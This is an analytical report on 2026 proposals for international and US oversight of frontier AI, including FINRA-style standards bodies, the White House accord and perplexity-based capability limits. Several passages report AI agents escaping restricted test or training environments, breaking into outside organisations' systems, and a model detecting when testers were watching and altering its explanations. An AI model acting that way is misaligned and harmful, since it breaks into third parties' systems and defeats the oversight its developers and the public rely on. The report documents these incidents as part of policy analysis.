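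The forum would also help OpenAI, which sells access to its models. Foreign customers had just watched Washington cut off Anthropic's models overnight, and agreed rules would make American AI a safer purchase. Allies shared this legitimate aim. But Altman had warned in Delhi against centralising AI in one country, and a US-led forum that decided who could use the best models would give the United States a great deal of power. He could reply that the United States already has this power and that rules would at least restrain it. They would do so only if they bound Washington even when it wanted to block exports.

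it-daily's *Sam Altman Pushes for US-Led Global AI Watchdog* mentions reports that OpenAI had floated giving the Trump administration a 5 percent stake in the company. If that happened, the government leading the forum would own part of one of the companies the forum was meant to govern.

Altman also wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026). Fourteen months earlier, he had told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

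### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published the most detailed plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and that progress was outpacing scientists' understanding of the technology. He wanted the United States to take the first step by creating a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

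FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, grants its authority and oversees its work. FINRA writes and enforces rules and can fine firms that break them. Hassabis's body would likewise operate under federal oversight and get most of its money from the companies it supervised. He told Axios that most of the board should be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

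The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update it regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Universities and start-ups with weaker models would be exempt. Altman had told the Senate that he preferred a capability threshold to a compute threshold, and under this proposal an institution would set it.

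Frontier labs would at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days" before release. The body would test whether a model had dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and whether it tried to deceive people or bypass its safety measures. National laboratories and federal agencies would help with tests related to national security. The body would initially consult the companies about the tests, but Hassabis wanted it to learn to write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

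Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States, including foreign models and those whose weights anyone can download. Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

Hassabis's wording makes 30 days a maximum, so a company that shared its model two days before release would technically comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) instead describes the period as "at least 30 days". Trump's June order already asked for the same thing as Hassabis, so the voluntary stage would mostly move an existing arrangement into a new organisation, though one with more staff and its own computers. Even the full 30 days is much shorter than the more than six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4, and a newer model can do far more damage.

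Hassabis's boldest suggestion was that the body could start "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if matters became serious enough. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* called this remarkable for the head of an AI laboratory. Some researchers had just published "Plan A", which called for countries to delay superintelligence together, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis's proposal was smaller, and a US government could set it up by itself.

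He didn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary or whether a company could refuse. The body would also review a model only when its developer was nearly ready to release it, which is late to learn that development is going too fast. According to Kahn, OpenAI reported that same month that a model in internal testing had spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to post its results online. A review before public release would not have covered the model at that stage.

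In January, Hassabis had said a pause was no use unless the whole world agreed to it. His July plan relies on the American market to bring in foreign developers, and beyond that on persuasion. He wrote that it would be "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards" and that "ideally" other countries would then reach a consensus on the most serious risks, but he gave no procedure for this and reserved no seats for other governments. The plan's only trace of a CERN-style joint effort was a general wish to bring "the best minds together".

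### The seven questions

| Question | Altman, 1 July 2026 | Hassabis, 14 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Leading AI developers, and the countries and companies that use their models | Any developer whose model passes set benchmarks, wherever it is based |
| Who belongs? | Governments that accept the rules, with independent experts; the United States leads | A US body with a mostly independent board |
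| What may it inspect? | Capabilities and risks; companies, through regular certification | Models, up to 30 days before release |
| What may it stop? | Access to the most advanced models | At first nothing; later, release in the United States; perhaps coordinate a slowdown |
| How does it find cheating? | Certification; no reported method for finding hidden training | Tests of the models; no method for finding hidden training |
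| Who pays, and who hosts it? | No reported answer on payment; US-led | Mostly the industry; the United States |
| What is the first step, and when? | No reported date | Voluntary sharing, with the body running by the end of 2026 |

Hassabis's plan is far easier for a government to act on than OpenAI's 2023 essay. It specifies who would pay and when the body should start work, and it relies on a power the United States already has, control of its own market. It would also cover models that companies were about to sell, whereas the essay had exempted the systems that existed then. The July plans are therefore less open to the old charge that the companies were trying to escape rules for current products. Hassabis described the hacking abilities of existing models as "warning shots".

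Both men dropped the international inspectorate that the 2023 essay described. Hassabis did not mention tracking compute or energy to find hidden projects, and his proposed body would at first "encourage" his security rules. Neither man proposed a separate promise by states of the kind that nuclear inspectors verify.

Hassabis's slowdown loosely resembles the yearly cap on capability growth, which Altman had stopped mentioning after 2023. But the cap was meant to be a standing limit, while the slowdown is an emergency measure that someone would have to call for.

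Hassabis also largely followed the essay's order. Companies would volunteer, the United States would make the rules compulsory, and an international arrangement might come later. He designed an institution for the first two steps and left the third to other countries' goodwill. Altman started with the international arrangement but gave no comparable account of how companies' promises would become law.

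### A referee on the companies' payroll

The plan quickly won support from people who rarely agree. Kahn lists Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed it. Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful, and Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Broad approval from the companies the body would police is encouraging, but it may also mean they don't expect it to be very strict.

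FINRA's record partly supports that suspicion. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, said its fines were so low that some large firms would rather pay them than obey the rules. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. The consultancy works for lawyers who sue over securities, so it has a reason to look for lax enforcement, but it based its count on public records.

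An AI body would depend on its funders even more than FINRA does. Thousands of brokerages pay FINRA, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and any one of them could seriously damage the body by withholding its share. The IAEA depends on the United States and China in the same way. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the plan to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when the sellers of investments paid the agencies that rated those investments.

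Their remedy, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, is to split up the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, public-interest institutions would do the testing, and companies could pay for shared equipment. Each company would also sign a multiyear agreement tying its funding to access, including to models it uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. This would settle much of what Hassabis left open, but it needs a source of neutral money, which he didn't identify.

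The promise of compulsory tests is also fragile because a company that disliked them could say for years, with some justification, that the tests weren't ready. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory only after they prove effective and robust. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the science of testing frontier models is not yet mature, because models quickly reach top scores on benchmarks and change after certification. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report on AI safety, said he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to binding rules. A fixed date would prevent companies from delaying in this way, but it could make a poor test compulsory.

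### What the White House was willing to accept

Trump's advisers were divided. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, and that the dispute over Anthropic's models had deepened his clash with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 3 July Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser who was about to leave, ruled out a licensing agency like the one that approves medicines, telling the *Financial Times*, "There will not be an FDA for AI," according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*. The government was negotiating voluntary standards with AI companies on how they release models and who gets access at home and abroad, according to The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026).

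Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, carried by Claims Journal, 2026). The plan, which Bessent had helped develop, would create an independent regulator that reported to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was considering it, but Trump had not yet seen it. Officials wanted to reassure both Wall Street firms worried about hacking and technology companies that found the government's recent interventions unpredictable.

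That second motive probably explains much of the industry's enthusiasm. Anthropic had just lost access to its foreign customers overnight, and OpenAI had changed its GPT-5.6 release at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. For them, a body with published tests and a 30-day deadline is better than a sudden order from the Commerce Department, even if the body is sometimes strict. Hassabis called the Anthropic affair "a bit of a wake-up call".

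It was unclear what the new regulator would test, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate its powers to a self-regulatory body. But it regulates securities, and AI models are not securities. Compulsory tests would probably need an act of Congress.

CAISI, which Lehane had wanted to link to foreign institutes, was struggling. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had dropped its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic. Trump's June order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the new access arrangement and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role.

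By the end of July, the White House was reportedly considering a plan concerning American companies, roughly the domestic half of what Altman and Hassabis wanted, but had not agreed to it. The administration did expand its own international AI group that summer, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories after a summit in late June, but it deals with supply chains for chips and minerals. At the UN's dialogue in Geneva, the United States took part only at working level, and its delegate spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

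### Why China would heed an American body

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that the only reason Hassabis gave foreign companies to submit to the tests was that they would need to pass them to sell in the United States. That incentive could work for companies that want American customers. Kahn compares the approach to drug regulation, where many countries rely in practice on US Food and Drug Administration decisions. If the tests were good, they might become the world's standard without a treaty.

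It would not cover models that governments build for their own militaries or spy agencies and never put on sale. It would also be hard to apply to a Chinese company that posts its model's weights online for anyone to download. An American regulator could tell cloud companies not to offer the model, but people elsewhere would keep using it. Hassabis himself warned that within 18 months open models might have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control.

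A Chinese developer would also have to hand its unreleased model to an organisation that works with American national laboratories. The Chinese government would have good reason to refuse, just as the US government would if the tests took place in Shanghai. Nguyen and colleagues expect the body to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies because it would hold models from every frontier developer. They think even the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan would be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards, and they want to reserve seats for allied governments from the start.

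After the June talks, China called for an AI organisation open to all countries. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year before. In his speech at that month's Shanghai conference, Xi argued against any one country dominating AI and offered Chinese technology and training to developing nations. Altman's forum and Xi's organisation were therefore offering AI access to some of the same countries, and the Chinese offer seems to have come with fewer conditions. Countries that can choose between them are less likely to accept strict rules from either.

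Chinese competition also weakened the case for domestic testing. Sacks called Kimi K3 "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Altman and the senators had made the same argument in 2025, and it gets stronger each time a Chinese company catches up.

### What the companies asked of legislators

US lobbying disclosures are poor evidence of whether OpenAI's requests matched Altman's speeches, because companies list the bills and issues they lobbied on but needn't state their positions. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), which OpenAI published on 15 July, is better evidence.

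Lehane asked for federal testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger CAISI, and for "clear requirements" on their developers, including independent audits, reports of serious incidents, strong security and protection for whistleblowers. He called a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "a productive step forward". Until Congress acted, he wanted states to copy one another's laws, and he praised those of California, New York and Illinois.

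This is a real change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked the White House for a voluntary arrangement in 2025. The fund backed by Brockman had set out to defeat the sponsor of New York's law, the RAISE Act. By July 2026 OpenAI was asking for some of the national rules that its 2023 essay had proposed as a step before an international agency. In the interview with Axios that September, Altman said he had expected Congress to pass a "basic framework" after his first testimony. He blamed Congress's failure to do so on the difficulty of regulating a fast-moving technology, but for part of that time OpenAI had been asking Washington not to make the rules compulsory.

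Lehane did not want states to conduct highly technical reviews or handle major national security risks, and he warned them against "policy creep". He did not ask for licences or for a power to stop a dangerous model's release. Altman had wanted both in 2023, and Hassabis now proposed a power to stop releases in the American market.

OpenAI was also working on technical standards. In June, its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* described the company's part in several existing efforts, including the international standards organisations' joint committee on AI. These efforts could produce standards for a future forum to adopt, though companies generally follow such standards by choice.

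Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials before he published his plan, and he was due to meet policymakers in Washington the following week. As far as the public record shows, he had never done this much for the CERN idea. But he published the plan as a personal essay, and in March 2025 Google had told the White House that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. Testing models before release might be compatible with that position, but slowing development would be much harder to reconcile with it.

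Neither company's requests included the forum. Lehane wrote that federal legislation would be "a strong foundation" for an international framework, and quoted Altman's proposal from the *Financial Times*. He did not ask Congress to authorise the forum, pay for it, or let experts from other countries test American models.

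## Calls for international standards after the security incidents, July to December 2026

In July 2026, while Altman and Hassabis were presenting their plans for a US-led body, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. The agents got round the limits on an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and IT systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) adds RubyGems, a public store of code, and notes that nobody had told the agents to do this. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also got into systems that their safety settings should have blocked, Inc. Russia (2026) reported. In September another OpenAI agent escaped from its training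 environment, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. Executives who wanted international oversight had until then mostly pointed to a future superintelligence. They could now point to break-ins by existing models during their developers' own tests. The review before public release that Hassabis had proposed might well not cover such incidents.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

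In late July, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Many of them presumably held shares in their employers that would lose value if the government slowed the companies down.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the signatories, wrote on 6 September that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had a shared set of safety standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* found the line odd coming from the head of research at "the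 company shipping fastest".

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. According to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), he proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and finally global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, but the other two steps also depended on others.

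The sequence resembles the one in OpenAI's 2023 essay, which also began with voluntary action by companies and put the international stage last. Global cooperation was a considerable shift for Amodei, though, who had proposed an "entente" of democracies in 2024. He may see the two as parts of one plan, in which a coalition gets ahead and then bargains. But a government that can't buy the best chips has little reason to slow down when the countries withholding them ask it to.

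Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". In these endorsements, neither man committed to anything specific on global cooperation.

Outsiders could soon check the part about evaluators, and it began badly at OpenAI. The company fired three researchers in early October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

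People outside the company cannot easily tell who is right, but the dispute shows how weak an evaluator's position is when access depends on the company's goodwill. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, has a legal right of access. CNBC also found no settled answer on who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

### The Security Council meeting

On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to The Next Web's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The next day the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France convened the meeting, and Yoshua Bengio, Altman and Amodei addressed the members.

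Altman told the UN Security Council that the two main dangers he saw were losing control of the future to AI and letting AI concentrate power in too few hands. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he argued no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent. He said companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control.

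This call went further than the 2023 essay in one respect, because the essay's list of powers for an international authority did not explicitly include power over training. Taken literally, the call would stop frontier development, since nobody can show that the risk is zero, so in practice somebody would have to decide when a company's case is strong enough.

His practical requests were more modest. He wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He added that the standards should not entrench the established companies and should suit both open and closed models.

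Altman was addressing the Security Council, the only body in the nuclear system that can punish a state for breaking its promises, but governments could do everything he asked for without a Council resolution. National regulators would test their own companies' models and exchange the results, much as aviation authorities do. Anything stricter would first require common standards, because inspectors need an agreed test before they can say that a developer has failed it.

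He also said that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again if necessary, according to Stanciuc. The September pause made this promise somewhat more credible.

### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

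The two countries an AI inspectorate would most need as members had thus agreed to talk. An incident channel could be useful because an agent that escapes in one country can reach computers in the other within minutes. But it would help only after something had gone wrong, and only if a government knew what its companies' agents had done and was willing to admit it.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary domestic accord at the White House. It is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Under the accord, advanced labs should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. Trump also encouraged them to work with an independent auditor. He called the accord "almost a constitution", but his administration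 gave no details of how it would work.

David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". He said that model generations are now only weeks apart. After a long negotiation over access, an auditor might therefore find that the company has already replaced the model.

By early November, Trump had given the accord some institutional support by formally establishing a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* describes the force's focus as procedures for reporting breaches, hacks and rogue models. Trump also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers.

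CAISI, which does the government's testing, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry, while others thought closeness to the president might bring it money and attention.

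CAISI could use more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets and well under a tenth of what the IAEA spends on verification. In May, Chris Lehane suggested building a global body by linking CAISI with other countries' institutes, but six months later CAISI was in worse shape.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier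 AI.

Like Hassabis's July framework, the plan is modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight too. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites a report by The Information that the White House had drafted an executive order for a regulator run jointly with industry. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

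Losing federal oversight matters a great deal to a body modelled on FINRA, whose rules stockbrokers obey because federal law backs them. Hassabis wanted his proposed body's tests to become compulsory for models sold in the United States, which only the government can require. Without government backing, the Authority could embarrass or expel a member, but the member could keep selling its models. The Next Web noted that nobody had set out the body's enforcement powers.

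The working group had made more progress on what the Authority would do:

- support tests by third parties before a company deploys a model
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out promises they have already made voluntarily
- accredit independent auditors

The group had not settled whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up with frontier models and wanted the Authority to run its own tests as well. They had not decided how the two would divide the work.

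A company may hide less from testers paid by the industry than from a government office that reports to the White House, but the public has less reason to trust those testers' results. CAISI can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, which a private body would have to get from the government. The companies' doubts about CAISI's capacity seem reasonable given its limited budget and lack of a director, and OpenAI had itself asked policymakers to give CAISI more money.

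Zuckerberg and Huang argued that such rules would protect the three largest labs from smaller competitors. Both have interests of their own, since Meta competes with all three labs and Nvidia gains when more developers buy chips. Their objection is also weaker in the short run, because the working group did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or most open-source developers, so the burden would fall first on the founders. However, the Authority would also set the benchmarks for when another company's model is powerful enough to need evaluation, so three companies could decide when their rivals come under the rules.

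Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord a few days later. The accord leaves each company to monitor itself, whereas the Authority would have competitors write the standards, which probably explains why the two companies could accept the accord but oppose the Authority.

The names under discussion suggest that the founders wanted political cover from both parties. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a Republican former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Sriram Krishnan, who as a White House adviser had ruled out an "FDA for AI" that July, was also on the list. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, which evaluates AI models, was a candidate for scientific adviser. The group had not approached everyone on the list.

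A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety organisation founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions just to respond to public worry. The Authority would need to publish a failing result for one of its founders to dispel that suspicion.

### Altman's three endgames

In the week of 13 October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the race to superintelligence might end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported his remarks, relying on unnamed people. The other accounts derive from that article, so the details depend on those people's memories.

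The first endgame was an international body like the IAEA. It would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor computing power worldwide, as OpenAI's 2023 essay proposed. It would need the cooperation of countries that build frontier models, including China. Infobae and The News International report that Altman favoured this outcome. Inc. Russia reports only that OpenAI's position was unclear and that its leaders meant to choose within a year.

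Altman called another possibility the "Demis plan", after Hassabis. The big laboratories would merge, or work under a single organisation like CERN that supplied models to its member countries. Hassabis's 2024 proposal was somewhat different, as he wanted countries to agree on safe designs and then build their own systems from them. Altman's version puts one supplier in charge, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that April that power over superintelligence should be decentralised among people.

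In the last scenario, the "Eliezer plan", one developer builds an AI that improves itself and grows so rich that it can cut every rival off from chips, or in Altman's phrase "melt everyone else's GPUs", the processors that train AI models. Altman named the plan after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, and explained that he had included it for completeness. One of the sources said some employees took the name as a dig at Anthropic.

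Infobae describes the Standards Authority as a reduced version of the "Demis plan". The comparison is a stretch, because a standards body leaves the laboratories separate and competing. If the Authority resembles either an IAEA or a CERN, it is closer to a small, private and purely American IAEA.

Altman also complained that there were few proposals for a speed limit on AI development and hardly any workable ones. In the same meeting he reportedly said that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to its competitors. Three weeks earlier he had promised the Security Council that OpenAI would slow down unilaterally when it had to.

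The two statements can both be sincere. A company may be able to pause for a few weeks but not to fall a year behind, particularly when it is preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic were that autumn. Fear of losing ground would also give Altman a motive for favouring the agency, because its rules would hold back every competitor at once. But the remark suggests that he won't wait for one. He had forecast in February that early versions of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, which makes a year a long time to spend choosing a policy.

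### Measuring intelligence by perplexity

Pachocki (2026) made the most detailed proposal for limiting the pace of AI development in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay he published on OpenAI's website on 22 November. He argued that developers should compare their models by "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts text. He also proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

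A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, researchers take text it has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities, with the sign reversed:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

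Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The logarithms are −0.69 and −1.39, so the log-perplexity is 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.8, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists the scores OpenAI disclosed. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from these scores, assuming natural logarithms, and the last is the geometric mean.

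| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 2.69 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Below 0.80 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Below 2.23 | Above 45% |
| 0.76 | A model that began solving open mathematics problems | 2.14 | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, expected | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

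A perplexity threshold avoids two problems with other thresholds. Tests of particular tasks go out of date as models master them, whereas there is always more text to predict. A compute threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips, but perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Pachocki expected a perplexity threshold to work even if AI systems took over much of the research.

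He also listed the metric's weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes. Companies test on different data, and the score does not correspond to any task that people care about. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, makes the model far more capable without improving its score. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its system more powerful by training it to reason longer. Nobody knows the lowest score that real text allows, and Pachocki expected that as models approach it, ever smaller improvements in the score would bring ever larger leaps in capability.

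The measurement would have to be precise, because in the published figures the gap between a model that solves open mathematics problems and the next expected jump is only 0.06 to 0.08. A different choice of test text could easily shift a score by more than that. OpenAI measured these scores on text from its own internal codebase, which Google and Anthropic can't use and OpenAI is unlikely to share.

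Companies usually gain by making their models look better on benchmarks than they are, but a limit on intelligence would also give a company near the line a reason to make its model look worse, perhaps by leaving text like the test's out of the training data. Inspectors would need a test that the developers had never seen, along with access to the model itself to confirm that the developer had submitted the right one.

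The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises OpenAI, welcomed the proposal with a reservation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), he called perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures and thanked OpenAI for disclosing its scores despite the real disadvantage to itself. OpenAI has already carried out this part of its plan. No other laboratory had publicly responded when Infobae reported on the essay the following day in *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026).

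### The limits proposed on 30 November

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman turned the idea into company policy in a post called "People must remain in control of the future". They called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They also said developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

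The first principle is the more unusual. Altman and Brockman argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding, so solving alignment would not by itself justify building it. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In a post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this "a high-level idea" and wrote that the details would matter a lot.

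Perplexity fits this principle poorly because the scores OpenAI disclosed compare models with each other, not with people. It suits the second principle better, where a threshold only has to mark when a developer must stop and produce evidence.

For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman wanted that evidence to concern monitorability, or whether people can still tell what a model is doing. Researchers now monitor models mainly by reading their chain of thought. Brockman had warned earlier that month that this may stop working as models do more computing without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Tom's Hardware reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, had already begun to detect when testers were watching and to alter its explanations.

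Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Their joint 2023 proposal for an international inspectorate partly addressed the last two points, but the new proposal has no agency, international or national, to do the checking.

The 2023 essay's yearly cap limited how fast capabilities could grow, but it had no unit of measurement. The 2026 version limits the level a model may reach until its developer has the safeguards to go further, however long that takes. This is a better design because a yearly cap would allow dangerous models that arrived slowly and hold back safe ones. The 2026 version also fits Altman's old objection to pauses set by the calendar. Amodei's September essay, which called for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", is closer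 to the 2023 cap than OpenAI's new proposal is.

The limits now have a proposed unit and a set of published scores, which is more than the cap ever had, but the proposal no longer includes the organisation that was supposed to enforce the cap. Pachocki's forecast may help explain why. He thought AI might bring rapid fundamental advances in training as early as 2027, too fast for work on monitoring to keep up. Governments could not negotiate an inspectorate by then, but a few companies might conceivably agree on a numerical limit.

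Such an agreement would be fragile. Altman and Brockman wrote that shared standards are needed so that cautious developers are not put "at a competitive disadvantage". Fear of that disadvantage would also lead each company to suspect the others of secretly breaking the agreement. American competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so the companies would probably want at least the government's blessing.

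| Question | Standards Authority, as reported in September | OpenAI's limits, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of models above benchmarks it would set; at first probably not Meta | Every frontier developer |
| Who belongs? | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; wider membership undecided | Developers that agree |
| What may it inspect? | Models, through third-party tests and perhaps its own | Perplexity scores and evidence of safeguards; no inspector named |
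| What may it stop? | No powers announced | Development past a threshold; no penalty named |
| How does it find cheating? | Accredited auditors and incident reports | No answer |
| Who pays, and who hosts it? | No reported answer; on FINRA's model, the companies | No answer |
| What is the first step, and when? | Launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027 | Agreement on a first limit; no date |

### What the companies wanted from Congress

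On the day of OpenAI's post, Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Amodei had taken a similar position in June, when he published an essay alongside a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, which Anthropic intended to support with substantial money.

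OpenAI's position on American law was still roughly the one Lehane had set out in July, and it did not include a power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Republic World does not mention such a power among Amodei's requests either, though "oversight" could include it. This is now the main gap between what the companies say in speeches and what they ask of legislators. Altman told the Security Council that companies should not train models they can't show to be controllable, and OpenAI's November principles would forbid a developer to pass a threshold without safeguards, but both rules need someone with the power to make a company stop.

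No law was imminent. Congress moved slowly before the November midterm elections, and the White House was not pressing for new rules. Brockman, who signed the November post, was a main backer of Leading the Future, a fund that had opposed supporters of state AI laws during the election season.

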